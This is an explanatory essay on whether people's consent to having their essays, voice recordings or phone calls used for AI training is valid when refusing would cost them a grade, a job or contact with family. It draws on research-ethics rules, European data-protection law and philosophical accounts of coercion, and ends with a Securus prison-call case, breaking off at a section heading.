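# Consent to AI training when people cannot refuse

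## What consent does and what research ethics requires of it

AI companies train models on writing, speech, images and records of behaviour that people produced for other purposes. They often justify this by saying that people consented, usually by accepting terms of use. That justification is weaker when people could not realistically have refused. Employees, students, prisoners and people who rely on one dominant social network are often in this position, because the party asking for their data, or an ally of that party, controls something they need. Research ethicists call this a dependent relationship.

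Suppose a university student has to submit an essay to pass a course, and the university accepts essays only through an outside company's website. The site's terms license each essay to the company for AI training, so the student must accept them or fail. Many students wouldn't mind the licence, but a student who objected to it would accept too, so acceptance is poor evidence of what any student wanted.

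### What training does with the essay

A language model is a very large set of numbers used to predict the next word in a text. During training, software runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction for each word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the prediction more accurate. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The student's essay contributes small adjustments, as do a vast number of other documents, and the finished model contains no separate file of the essay that an engineer could find and delete. Models do sometimes memorise passages well enough to reproduce them, but even then the passage is spread across numbers that also affect other predictions.

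If the student, who is the data subject (the person who produced the data or whom it describes), withdraws consent a year later, the company can erase its stored copy of the essay and leave it out of the next model. Removing the essay's influence from the existing model is much harder. The dependable method is to retrain the model from the start without the essay, and few companies would pay to do that for one person. Researchers have developed cheaper approximations, called machine unlearning, but it is hard to verify that these have removed everything. Article 7 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets people withdraw consent at any time, but earlier processing that relied on the consent remains lawful.

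A patient who quits a drug trial stops taking the drug. Someone whose essay is used to train an AI has no equivalent option, because the training may be over before they change their mind. Their consent therefore depends almost entirely on the original agreement.

Companies also have a growing reason to seek such agreements. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) observed that developers had already used the publicly accessible writing online and were turning to privately held data. It also noted that companies had been quietly changing their terms of service to allow training on more of what their users had given them.

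### What consent changes

Consent changes what other people may do to someone. The philosopher Collin O'Neil (2018) explains this through rights in *Consent in Clinical Research*. A person who consents purports to waive a right, and the consent is valid if it succeeds. On this account, a researcher who acts on valid consent does not wrong the subject by doing something that would otherwise have infringed that right.

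Consent is therefore necessary only where there is a right to waive, and even a harmless procedure can require it. O'Neil recalls the researchers who injected patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital with live cancer cells without telling them what the injection contained. The researchers argued that it posed no serious risk, but they had still infringed the patients' right to decide what happens to their bodies.

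One can reasonably ask whether training on someone's data infringes any right. Epidemiologists routinely study medical records without asking the patients, and O'Neil calls the practice fairly uncontroversial as long as the records stay confidential. The answer is less settled for stored blood and tissue, since it depends on whether people keep privacy or property rights in their samples. The comparison a defender of AI training could draw between the essay and medical records is weak, because the student wrote the essay and would ordinarily own the copyright. The company also asks for a licence, which would be odd if nobody had a right to waive.

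Valid consent requires capacity, information and voluntariness, all of which appear in the first principle of *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947. Capacity is the ability to make the particular decision in question. O'Neil points out that an adult might be able to decide about a treatment but not about a similarly complex study. Information means that the person knows and understands what they are agreeing to. Voluntariness means, roughly, that the agreement is free of the kinds of pressure that would invalidate it.

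The student is an adult capable of making decisions, and the company could fix any gap in information by rewriting its terms in plain language. But even if the student understood every clause, refusing would still mean failing the course. The student's consent may therefore not be voluntary, and the same doubt applies to the employee and the prisoner. The discussion from here on concerns voluntariness.

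### The rules on pressure

Judges and lawyers at the Nuremberg trials developed *The Nuremberg Code* as a standard for the physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code* requires that a subject be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice", without force, fraud, deceit, duress, over-reaching or any other form of constraint or coercion. This covers the subject's situation as well as the experimenter's conduct. The Code also makes everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment personally responsible for the quality of the consent, and nobody may hand that duty to someone else with impunity. By that standard, the essay company could not excuse itself by citing the university's submission policy.

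The definitions that American ethics boards use came three decades later. Congress set up a national commission on human research in 1974, and the commission published its principles in the Belmont Report (1979). It held that agreement to take part in research is valid only if voluntary, and that this requires conditions free of two things:

- Coercion, which occurs when one person intentionally presents another with an overt threat of harm in order to get compliance.
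- Undue influence, which occurs through an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward, or some other overture of that kind, again in order to get compliance.

The commission added that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue influence if the subject is especially vulnerable. It said that unjustifiable pressure usually arises when people "in positions of authority or commanding influence" urge a course of action, especially where they could impose sanctions. A teacher who controls a student's grade fits that description.

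The line between coercion and undue influence is unclear. The Belmont Report lists a threat to withdraw health services that a person is entitled to as an example of undue influence. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, uses almost the same threat as its example of coercion. OHRP also counts implicit threats as coercion, while the Belmont Report mentions only overt ones. The report acknowledges that influence runs along a continuum and that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends.

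The essay case does not clearly fit either definition. Nobody offers the student an excessive reward. Failing the course is a harm, but the university may have made its rule to collect coursework or catch plagiarism, not to obtain licences. The pressure also comes from the university rather than from the company that receives the consent. Much about the student's case depends on when a lack of alternatives amounts to coercion, which philosophers dispute.

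Federal agencies turned the commission's principles into regulations. The general part, which many agencies share, is called the Common Rule, and its text appears in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Investigators may seek consent only under circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence", and they must tell subjects that refusing brings no penalty and no loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to. No consent form may make subjects appear to give up legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. Before the research starts, an institutional review board, a committee of at least five members including someone from outside the institution, checks that the study meets these requirements. If subjects are likely to be vulnerable to pressure, the board must also check that the study includes additional safeguards. Separate parts of the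 regulations cover prisoners and children.

Under OHRP's non-binding guidance on minimizing pressure on students, an investigator who offers extra credit for joining a study must also offer a non-research way to earn it that takes comparable time and effort. The same applies when a course requires students to take part in research. OHRP sees essentially the same problem with employees, who may worry that their decision will affect a performance review or promotion. That worry matters even if it is only the employee's perception. The essay arrangement falls short of this guidance because the student has no other way to pass. The university could fix this by accepting essays by email.

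The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, addresses dependence in its Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964 and revised in 2024. Under the 2024 text, researchers must take particular care when a prospective participant depends on them or may consent under duress. In those situations, a qualified person who is independent of the relationship must seek the consent. This is a sensible remedy when people find it awkward to refuse their own doctor, but it helps less when refusal carries a fixed penalty. The essay company is already independent of the relationship between student and teacher, yet a student who refuses still fails.

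### When researchers may go ahead without asking

American review boards can also waive consent altogether. To do so under the Common Rule, a board must find and document that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
2. the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the work with the identities removed;
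4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. the subjects will receive further pertinent information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

If someone has declined to give broad consent to the storage and future research use of their identifiable data, a review board cannot waive consent for those uses.

A company that wanted a waiver for the essays would struggle to show that getting consent is impracticable. It already shows every student a page of terms, so a separate question about training would cost it almost nothing. It might reply that too many students would say no. O'Neil distinguishes two reasons researchers skip consent. Some skip it because asking would take so much time and money that the study would no longer be worthwhile, and they can still believe that the subjects would have agreed. Others skip it because they expect refusals. O'Neil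 finds this second reason highly questionable because it assumes that people would not consent if asked.

Researchers can avoid the consent requirement more easily by removing names. When a researcher did not collect data through direct contact with a person, the Common Rule protects that person as a human subject only if the information is private and the researcher knows or could readily find out whose it is. A researcher who received the essays from the university with all identifying details removed would have no human subjects, so the rule would not require consent. The rule also exempts the reuse of identifiable private information if it is publicly available, or if researchers record it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects and do not contact or re-identify them.

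These provisions make sense if exposure is the harm to prevent, but they do nothing for a student who objects to having written free material for somebody's product, because the essay is just as useful for training without a name on it. It's also unclear how well anyone can remove identifying details from free-form writing, which may mention a home town or an illness. Because identifiability changes with technology, the Common Rule requires agencies to reexamine what counts as identifiable within a year and at least every four years after that, with advice from experts in re-identification.

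### Why these rules don't bind most AI companies

On a plain reading, the Common Rule does not cover most commercial training. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and a company that trains a model with its own money usually isn't doing such research. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, whereas a company training a commercial model mainly wants a product. If the company has removed names or taken the material from public websites, the provisions on identifiability are another reason the rule would not apply. The rule would be more likely to cover a university team that trained a model on student records with a federal grant.

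This report uses the research rules as an ethical standard, and someone could fairly object to that. The rules grew out of experiments on people's bodies, some of them lethal, and businesses reuse customer data every day without an ethics board. The objection has some force on the question of how much protection people need. The Belmont Report says the extent of protection should depend on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit, and licensing an essay is far less dangerous than getting an injection. But low risk doesn't make a pressured agreement voluntary. It may mean that a company needs no agreement, in which case the company should defend its use of the data on that ground instead of pointing out that people clicked "agree".

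In the Belmont Report, the commission also asked whether researchers were choosing groups such as welfare patients, racial minorities and people in institutions "simply because of their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". The same worry applies to AI training. A collection of essays that students had to submit is attractive to a developer at least because it is easily available.

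### The European test of free consent

European data protection law binds companies, including AI developers, when they process personal data within its scope. Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given", specific, informed and unambiguous. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment. The preamble adds that consent "should not provide a valid legal ground" where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation that controls the data, particularly if that organisation is a public authority. The formal presumption against consent is narrower and applies to bundling. Consent is presumed not to be free if a service depends on it but doesn't need the data use in question, or if people cannot consent separately to different uses where that would be appropriate. The student's licence looks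 like a clear example of bundling, since a website can accept an essay without training a model on it.

The European Data Protection Board brings together the national regulators. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the Board considered it unlikely that employees could refuse their employer without fear or real risk of detriment. It concluded that employees can give free consent only in exceptional circumstances, when the choice has no adverse consequences at all. For example, an employer may ask employees for consent to be filmed in the office if those who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming. A public school may likewise ask students for permission to print their photographs in a magazine, as long as those who refuse lose nothing by it.

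The deciding factor in these examples is what a person loses by refusing. An American board looks for someone who threatens or makes an improper offer. The European regulators can find consent invalid even when no one has done either, which brings them closer to the "so situated" wording of the Nuremberg Code. They have extended this approach to large online platforms. In an opinion on services that make users either consent or pay, the EDPB (2024) listed factors for judging an imbalance of power: the platform's market position, whether users are locked in or would lose their network by leaving, how far they rely on the service, and who its main audience is.

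In Europe, an organisation may still be able to use personal data lawfully when consent is invalid, because consent is only one of six lawful grounds. The EDPB expects employers to rely on the others for most of what they do with staff data. One of these, legitimate interests, lets an organisation use data without consent if the person's interests do not outweigh its own. The person also has a right to object.

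### Other forms of permission

Organisations that cannot get freely given consent from each person, or don't want to ask for it, use several other arrangements that are often also called "consent".

Under an opt-in, an organisation uses the data only if the person actively agrees. Knodel and colleagues recommend this for AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps, with the feature off by default. They warn that meaningful consent also depends on how much a single agreement covers and how people manage it over time. An opt-in guarantees only that the person took the step of agreeing, as the student did.

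Under an opt-out, the organisation uses the data unless the person objects. Silence may mean agreement, but it may equally mean that the person never opened the email. The preamble to the European Union's data protection regulation therefore rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent. Similarly, OHRP says that a school study does not meet the requirement for parental permission if parents return a form only when they object, although a board may be able to waive the requirement. An opt-out may still be part of a good justification for using data, but that justification cannot rest on the person's agreement.

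Institutional consent is when a body such as a university authorizes the use of data about its members. Research rules give institutions a smaller role than the term suggests. Under the Common Rule, an institution's officials may stop a study that the review board has approved, but they may not approve a study without the board's approval.

Proxy consent is authorization by one person, such as a parent, on behalf of another who cannot consent. The Belmont Report calls for a proxy who is likely to understand the subject's situation and act in the subject's best interest. O'Neil notes that subjects who cannot consent usually keep a veto if they are capable of exercising one. The student has the capacity to consent and lacks only a tolerable way to refuse, so a university that signed on the student's behalf would be making a decision the student was capable of making.

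## When the lack of an alternative makes consent invalid

Almost everyone who writes about consent agrees that someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber has not validly consented, but they disagree about why. Some say the consent is invalid because all the victim's alternatives are terrible. Others say it is invalid because the robber threatens to do something the robber has no right to do. Robbery has both features, so it can't show which explanation is right. But a person who gives up data to keep a job or an account may have no good alternative even though nobody has clearly wronged her.

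Three versions of one example help to separate the explanations:

- In the dismissal version, a call centre wants to train a speech model on its workers' recorded calls, and the manager tells a worker to sign a release or lose her job.
- In the bonus version, the call centre pays $500 to each worker who signs, and anyone who refuses keeps her job on the same terms.
- In the service version, a woman uses a messaging service to reach her friends and customers, and the company tells her to accept training on her voice messages or do without the service.

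Refusal is possible in all three cases. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* reserves the word "compulsion" for making an option impossible, whereas coercion "destroys its appeal by increasing its cost". So pointing out that the worker could have resigned doesn't answer her complaint, since the robber's victim could also have refused.

### Looking only at the person's options

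On the first account, consent is involuntary if the person is under a controlling influence or agrees only because she has no acceptable alternative. Philosophers call such an account value-neutral because we can apply it without first deciding whether anyone acted wrongly.

Bioethicists often count only two kinds of controlling influence: deliberate acts by other people and a loss of self-control, which mental illness can cause. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* argues that social circumstances can be a third kind, because they can pressure someone into joining a clinical trial while leaving her self-control intact.

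The account is attractive because it gives weight to the person's own position. If refusing would ruin her, she cannot decide based on what she thinks of the data use, no matter who or what caused her predicament. The account is also fairly easy to apply, and European regulators do something close to it when they ask whether a person can refuse without detriment.

In the dismissal version, this account makes consent invalid for a worker who can't afford to lose her job and valid for a colleague with another job waiting. In the service version, whether the woman's consent is valid depends on how badly she would manage without the service. The result is more awkward in the bonus version, where most workers could turn down $500 but one who will be evicted without it has no acceptable alternative. Her consent would be invalid although the company made her the same offer as everyone else.

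The usual counterexample to the view that consent is invalid without an acceptable alternative is a patient with appendicitis. He agrees to an operation after the surgeon tells him he will probably die without it. If the view were correct, the surgeon would be operating without valid consent. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* treats life-saving treatment as decisive against the view, and adds that the surgeon's offer is irresistible "precisely because it is so good for me".

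In the lecture *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research* (2012), the ethicist Alan Wertheimer argued that coerced people usually have no reasonable alternative, but that it is a mistake to conclude that this is what makes it coercion. He gave an example in which the mistake may have mattered. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had planned to test a gene therapy on infants with a usually fatal metabolic disorder, but others persuaded them to recruit adults instead, because adults could consent. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of the disorder, joined the trial in 1999 and died of an immune reaction. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had said that parents of dying infants cannot give informed consent because they are "coerced by the disease of the child". Wertheimer disagreed, because the lack of a reasonable alternative doesn't invalidate the parents' consent, just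 as it doesn't invalidate the surgical patient's.

A defender of the value-neutral account can reply that the patient's consent is involuntary but still valid. This keeps the account of voluntariness but means giving up the idea that involuntary consent is always invalid. The defender then needs another way to distinguish the surgeon from the robber, and the obvious one is that only the robber created the danger in order to get agreement.

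How hard it is to refuse can still be evidence that consent is invalid. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* argues that consent fails when someone exerts illegitimate control over the person, and that difficulty of resisting is only an imperfect proxy for such control. The proxy often works because severe threats are usually hard to resist, but it fails in the surgeon case.

### Looking at what the other party threatens

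Wertheimer and the bioethicist Franklin Miller argued in *Payment for research participation* (2008) that an offer of benefit cannot be coercion. In their test, one party coerces another in a way that invalidates consent only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The first party proposes to violate the other's rights, or to fail in an obligation to the other, if the other refuses.
2. The other has no reasonable alternative but to accept.

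The lack of an alternative is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The robber meets both conditions, but the surgeon meets only the second, because the surgeon doesn't propose to violate any of the patient's rights. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) points out that this remains true if the surgeon charges a fee, provided the patient has no right to free surgery.

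The test also protects poor people's power to make agreements. If poverty alone made consent invalid, a rule meant to help people in urgent need of money would leave them unable to validly accept a job or join a paid study.

Whether a proposal makes someone "worse off" depends on the baseline. *Payment in challenge studies* restates Wertheimer's first condition as a proposal to leave someone worse off than she would otherwise be. Wertheimer and Miller's own baseline is what the person is morally entitled to. The two baselines can give different answers in the dismissal version. A worker who loses her job is plainly worse off than if nobody had asked for her recordings, but on the moral baseline the answer also depends on whether her employer owed it to her not to dismiss her for refusing.

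Employment law doesn't settle that. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, but a legal dismissal can still break a moral obligation. A worker hired to answer phones at the call centre has a good argument that her job should not depend on supplying material for a different product. A voice actor hired to record training data can't make that argument, because recording the data is the job. Timing also matters. An applicant who learns of the release before she takes the job has lost nothing by either baseline, whereas someone who has worked there for ten years may have built her life around the job.

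The bonus is normally an offer, and the worker's consent is valid even if she badly needs the money. That would change if the $500 were part of her agreed pay and the company withheld it from anyone who refused to sign. The service version is usually an offer too, because a company has no general duty to give a stranger an account. But the company owes the woman the service if she has already paid for a year, or if a law entitles users to the service without the training.

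The obvious weakness of this test is that people who disagree about workers' rights will disagree about coercion in the same cases, and the test can't settle their dispute. Blackmail raises another difficulty. I might be free to reveal your affair, and you are free to give me $1,000, yet it seems wrong for me to demand $1,000 for my silence. Similarly, an employer might be entitled to dismiss a worker but not to threaten her with dismissal to get her recordings. *Coercive offers and research participation*, a commentary on Wertheimer and Miller, agreed they were right to question whether genuine offers can coerce, but asked for a fuller explanation of the cases where an offer does seem coercive.

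### What people who oversee research think

Many people who oversee research disagree with Wertheimer and Miller, at least when the question is abstract. In *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement*, Largent, Grady and colleagues (2012) surveyed people on the mailing database of an American research ethics organisation and received 610 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 44 percent. Just over half of respondents had served on an ethics board, and 36 percent were serving on one at the time.

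Almost everyone (91 percent) agreed that threatening people with harm if they don't join a study is coercion. But 65 percent also thought payment was coercive if it got people to join when they otherwise would not, and 82 percent thought it was coercive if the offer made people feel they had no reasonable alternative.

The researchers then described Mary, who had lost her job and joined an early malaria vaccine trial because she needed the money. She felt she had "no reasonable alternative but to participate", almost the same wording as the abstract question. Only 24 percent thought she had been coerced, although 64 percent thought she had been unduly influenced. Most of the same people didn't apply the value-neutral account to Mary, so it's hard to read the 82 percent as a considered commitment to that account.

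Largent and Wertheimer, who co-authored the survey, replied to its respondents in *Concerns Over Coercion and Undue Influence are Slowing the Pace of Valuable Clinical Research*. They argued that coercion always involves a threat of harm, so an offer of payment never coerces, however much someone needs the money. They also distinguished coercion from undue influence, which many respondents seemed to regard as milder coercion. On their account, undue influence distorts a person's perception of the risks and benefits, whereas someone who gives in to a threat may be reasoning perfectly well.

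Wertheimer and Miller devised the test that most respondents contradicted and also helped run the survey, so they were hardly neutral. But their complaint about inconsistency is fair. The survey report notes that nobody would think a $1,000 speaking fee unduly influenced a bioethicist, even one who would not have given the talk for free.

The distinction is useful in the bonus version. A worker might sign because $500 this month distracts her from the possibility that a model will imitate her voice for years. According to Wertheimer's lecture, one way an inducement can become undue is by leading someone to give too much weight to immediate gains and too little to later harms. If that happened, the remedy would be to help her understand the risk, and perhaps to give her more time. Her need for the money wouldn't be enough to show that it had happened.

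### When consent is valid but still costs the person some freedom

Millum and Garnett think the survey respondents had noticed something real and described it badly. They accept Wertheimer and Miller's account of coercion that undermines consent. They add a second kind, coercion as subjection, in which one person has to serve another's purposes. It is bad for the person, but it leaves her consent intact. A subjects B in this sense if:

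1. B does something because it is her only way to avoid an outcome she considers unacceptably bad;
2. A has got B to do it by helping to make it her only way out, which A can do simply by making an offer;
3. A is not acting only on reasons that also move B.

Their main example is a blood pressure drug trial in a part of sub-Saharan Africa where most people live on less than a dollar a day. The study pays about $100. An ethics committee calls the payment coercive and demands a large reduction. Millum and Garnett agree that participants may be under subjection, since they need the money and don't share the researchers' scientific aims. But subjection depends on how bad the alternative is, so cutting the payment would make things worse by giving participants less without making them any freer.

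They contrast this with an American study that pays healthy volunteers $5,000 to be infected with influenza. Most of the expected volunteers are college students, who may enrol only for the money. But for most of them the alternative is more debt or a dull job, which they can live with, so the large payment doesn't force them to enrol.

Subjection can also be permissible. Some HIV patients can get life-saving drugs only by joining an immune-disorder study that doesn't interest them. They must serve the researchers' purposes to stay alive, yet the study benefits them so much that running it is probably praiseworthy. Millum and Garnett therefore treat subjection as a harm to weigh against the benefits. They suggest recruiting people who have acceptable alternatives or share the study's goals, or else compensating participants well.

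In the dismissal version, a worker who can't afford to lose her job may suffer both kinds of coercion, because the manager threatens her and she has to serve a project she doesn't care about. In the bonus version, the worker facing eviction validly consents but may still be under subjection, and a smaller bonus would be a poor way to protect her. The woman in the service version is in a similar position if she can't manage without the service. The company could remove the problem by letting her use the service without the training, which is much easier than finding acceptable alternatives for people in extreme poverty.

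These three conditions may cover nearly every job. A cleaner who needs her wages and has no interest in the success of the office she cleans seems to meet them all. Millum and Garnett can accept this, because they think subjection comes in degrees and good pay can outweigh it. But then someone who objects to a data request because it is "coercive" in their sense must also show that the harm is serious, or that the company could easily have avoided it.

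### Unfair terms and social pressure

A valid agreement can also be unfair. Millum and Garnett adopt Wertheimer's analysis of exploitation, in which one party takes advantage of another's vulnerability to get an unfair share of the benefits. A drug company might pay trial participants very little because they are poor, then make a large profit from the drug. *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* notes that exploitation can happen with or without consent, and that the solution is to pay people enough for their burdens.

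Exploitation and subjection often occur together, but one can occur without the other. For example, researchers who gain almost nothing from a study might pay participants very little without taking an unfair share, but participants who desperately need the money are still under subjection.

The fair share is hard to calculate for training data. One worker's recordings may add almost nothing to a model trained on thousands of voices, so a fair price for them alone might be a few cents. But together the workers may have supplied everything that made the model useful, and the call centre may use it to replace some of them. A $500 bonus could therefore look generous as payment for one person's recordings but too small as a share of what all the recordings are worth together. Negotiating with the workers as a group would address this better than asking each of them to sign separately.

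In *Expanding the Frame of Voluntariness in Informed Consent*, the sociologist Jill Fisher (2013) introduced the term "structural coercion" for the way social, economic and political conditions compel people to enrol in clinical research. The term builds on the physician Paul Farmer's idea of structural violence, which *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* explains as harm that social arrangements do to people. Someone without access to treatment may join a trial to get it, although no researcher has threatened her. *The 'empty choice'* quotes Fisher's observation that people may even turn to research to protect themselves from such conditions.

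Fisher's argument is strongest when applied to who enrolls in trials overall. If poor people without health insurance fill the trials, checking each consent form will not reveal the problem, because each person may have understood the study and made a sensible decision. The Belmont Report raised a similar concern about choosing subjects because they are available.

It is less clear whether structural coercion makes consent invalid. In *'Guidance should have been there 15 years ago'*, a study of medical care for research participants in Malawi, people involved in research disagreed about whether providing extra care might be structural coercion. Many thought it was not, because participants were fully informed and volunteered, while others thought it might be, to some extent. If structural coercion made consent invalid, offering a sick person treatment could take away her power to agree to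 it, which brings back the problem of the surgical patient.

Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, drew on the law of informed consent to argue that a decision is involuntary only if it is caused by an external, intentional and illegitimate influence. In their view, poverty and workplace culture may profoundly affect a decision, but they don't make it involuntary except in extraordinary cases. Otherwise, no poor person or employee of an academic medical centre could voluntarily decide whether to join a study. They warned, however, that such conditions make deliberate pressure easier to apply and harder to detect, especially in prisons and hierarchical organisations.

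This helps with the service version. The woman may need the messaging service because everyone she knows uses it, and nobody planned that in order to get her voice messages. Those social circumstances make it effective to require training as a condition of using the service, but somebody at the company still decided to require it.

The requirement that the influence cause the choice has an awkward result in the dismissal version. The threat does not invalidate the consent of workers who would happily have signed anyway, but it does invalidate the consent of colleagues who signed only to keep their jobs. Because the threat hides which workers would have signed without it, the employer can find out which forms are valid only by withdrawing the threat and asking again.

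### Asking people whether they felt free

The same three researchers tried to measure voluntariness directly in an empirical study, also called *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*. They interviewed 88 people who had joined clinical trials in substance abuse, cancer, HIV, heart treatment or depression at one American university medical centre. They held the interviews a median of three weeks after participants had consented to the trial, and paid each participant $20. They asked about 14 possible motives, and about any offers, pressures and threats. Participants also completed two general measures of how free their decision had felt.

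Thirty-one people (35 percent) reported an offer, three (3 percent) reported pressure, and nobody reported a threat. Of the 31 with offers, 26 rated the offer's importance in the lower half of a ten-point scale. Of the 86 people with scores for perceived coercion, on a scale from zero to five, 65 scored zero and nobody scored above two. On a ten-point ladder, 73 of 85 rated their decision completely voluntary.

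These figures suggest that serious pressure was rare in these trials, but they don't show much about employees or users of online services. The participants had all agreed to a trial and then to let another research team contact them, so anyone who resented the first request had good reason to refuse the second. The sample was small and came from one centre. The researchers also acknowledged that people may not notice or report being influenced.

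The questions also reflect the researchers' theory. Free treatment was an especially important motive for people in the substance abuse trials. Fisher might see structural coercion there, but the researchers recorded free treatment as a reason for joining, not as a threat to voluntariness. Similarly, a survey of the call centre's workers could ask whether the manager threatened them or whether they could afford to refuse, and the two questions might produce very different percentages.

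One of the 88 interviews involved a workplace. A 36-year-old man joined a substance abuse treatment study after his boss suggested it. He rated the pressure five out of ten for both importance and unfairness. He said that half of his motivation was his own and that he was extremely pleased to be in the study. Pressure from a boss can evidently influence a decision without fully accounting for it.

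OHRP notes in its guidance that employees can also feel pressure that nobody has applied. Appelbaum and colleagues think a mistaken belief that one is under pressure may not make the choice legally involuntary, but they still consider it an ethical problem and suggest that researchers correct it before obtaining consent. In a workplace, the easiest correction would be to keep managers from learning who refused.

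### When the threat comes from someone else

The pressure to consent often comes from someone other than the organisation that wants the data. Suppose the call centre sells its recordings to an AI developer. The developer asks each worker for a release without threatening anyone, but the manager says that anyone who refuses will lose her job.

Millum (2013) argues in *Consent Under Pressure* that a third party's threat invalidates consent if it is both illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision. Some threats are too weak, as when a 16-year-old joins an epilepsy study as a healthy volunteer because his mother would be annoyed if he didn't. Unless something worse is likely, the researchers can expect him to be able to resist the threat of her annoyance. Other threats are strong but legitimate. If a woman tells her boyfriend to pay his share of the rent or she will leave him, he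 may dread her leaving more than a broken nose, but she has a right to leave, so his payment is valid.

Millum illustrates how an illegitimate threat invalidates consent by imagining a man who threatens to beat a woman unless she gives $500 to a bystander. The bystander innocently takes the money and hides it in a mattress. When the woman escapes and asks for the money back, the bystander should return it, because she never validly gave it to him. Valid consent requires the person with authority over a decision to make it herself, and here the man who threatened her made it for her.

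Others think consent can be valid even when a third party coerces it. The medical ethicists Mallary, Gert and Culver compared a husband's coercion of a patient to appendicitis, because both are facts about her life that she has to deal with. In Miller and Wertheimer's example, a pimp threatens to beat a woman unless she earns $500 that evening, and she offers a client sex for $100. They think the client is not guilty of rape, even if he knows about the threat, so her consent must be valid. Millum replies that a client who knows about the threat and has $100 to spare could give her the money. By insisting on sex, he uses the pimp's threat to get something he has no right to.

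The comparison with appendicitis is unconvincing for a related reason. A person who makes an illegitimate threat takes over a decision that belongs to someone else, which a disease cannot do.

Even when consent is invalid, the recipient may sometimes go ahead. In another of Millum's cases, someone threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist can't stop the threat, and she asks him to proceed because a tattoo is better than a beating, so he may do it. Millum's general rule is that the recipient may act on invalid consent if this would be a reasonable joint decision, one they would both reach if each took the other's interests as seriously as their own. Suppose a woman must sell her bicycle for $100 to avoid a beating, and the buyer, who needs a bicycle, can't afford to give $100 away. She would rather be given the money, but the sale is the best option they could reasonably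 agree on. If the recipient has an easy alternative that the victim would prefer, he must not act on her consent, though he may sometimes be free to walk away.

The AI developer has such an alternative. It could accept the worker's signed release, leave her recordings out of the training data and tell the manager nothing. She would keep her job, and the developer would lose a tiny fraction of its data. Millum suggests something similar for researchers who discover that a husband has ordered his wife to give blood for a study. They could pretend that she took part, and even give her a plaster to wear. If the developer knows about the threats and trains on the recordings anyway, it is taking advantage of the threats.

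Companies often won't know about the threats. Millum thinks an innocent recipient does no wrong by acting on invalid consent, but researchers who have reason to suspect a threat must find out more. If their own request prompted the threat, they probably also owe the victim some help. A developer that buys data from an employer could meet these duties by giving workers a confidential way to refuse, and should do so before training. Millum is less sure what an innocent bystander owes if he has already spent the $500, and a developer that learns of the threats after training is in much the same position.

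But if the employer has a right to demand the release, the threat is legitimate and the consent is valid, even if the worker hates signing. The earlier disagreement about what employers may demand remains when a third party is involved.

### Four facts to establish

To judge a real request for training data under these accounts, one has to know:

- Who was asked? A union, a university or a parent may have agreed while the data subject never had a chance to.
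- What did refusal cost? Losing a job and losing a convenient app are both costs, but only some costs leave a person without an acceptable alternative.
- Who set that cost, and by what right? The answer may be the organisation that wanted the data, a third party or nobody in particular, and even a deliberate threat may be legitimate.
- Could the data use be separated from the thing the person needed? A call centre can employ someone without training a model on her voice, whereas a studio can't pay someone to record training data without obtaining the data.

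## Prisoners' phone calls used to train a monitoring model

Securus Technologies runs and records phone calls for American prisons and jails. In 2023 it began building AI tools from its archive of recordings, according to a December 2025 MIT Technology Review report summarised in Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. Securus trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. By the time of the report, it had also been piloting a broader model for about a year at sites it refused to name. The software monitors live calls, and the company's president, Kevin Elder, says it can also analyse video calls, texts and emails. It flags signs of planned crimes, such as smuggling contraband into a prison, and human agents decide whether to act.

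Wilkins reports in *Prisoners Alarmed to Discover That a Startup Is Training an AI* that the company holds recordings from long before 2023. Several years' worth of the Texas calls must also predate the project. The people on those calls could not have agreed to this use of the recordings, because nobody had proposed it yet.

### Notice, recording and training

Prisoners usually know that the phone company records them. In New York City's jails, Securus Technologies plays an automated message to the prisoner and the person who answers. The message notifies them of the recording, which is different from getting their agreement. One could say that they agree by continuing to talk, though their only alternative is to give up the call.

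A prisoner might accept that officers listen for escape plans on phone calls but still object to a company using those calls to train its product. Prison Phone Justice thinks prisoners probably didn't know that their conversations could be used to train a model.

Securus could add a sentence about training to the message, but that would only fix the lack of information. Bianca Tylek, who directs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, calls the arrangement "coercive consent" because prisoners have no other way to reach their families. If consent requires an acceptable alternative, she is clearly right about many of them. Wertheimer and Miller's narrower test also depends on whether the prison owes inmates family contact without this condition. There is a good argument that it does, because the state confined them, took away their phones and chose the company that runs the prison phones.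 That makes the state responsible for their lack of alternatives, whereas an ordinary messaging company is not responsible for its users' lack of them.

If anything, Tylek's phrase is too generous to Securus, because it implies that prisoners agreed to the training, even if under coercion. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone asked them about it.

### The case for the model

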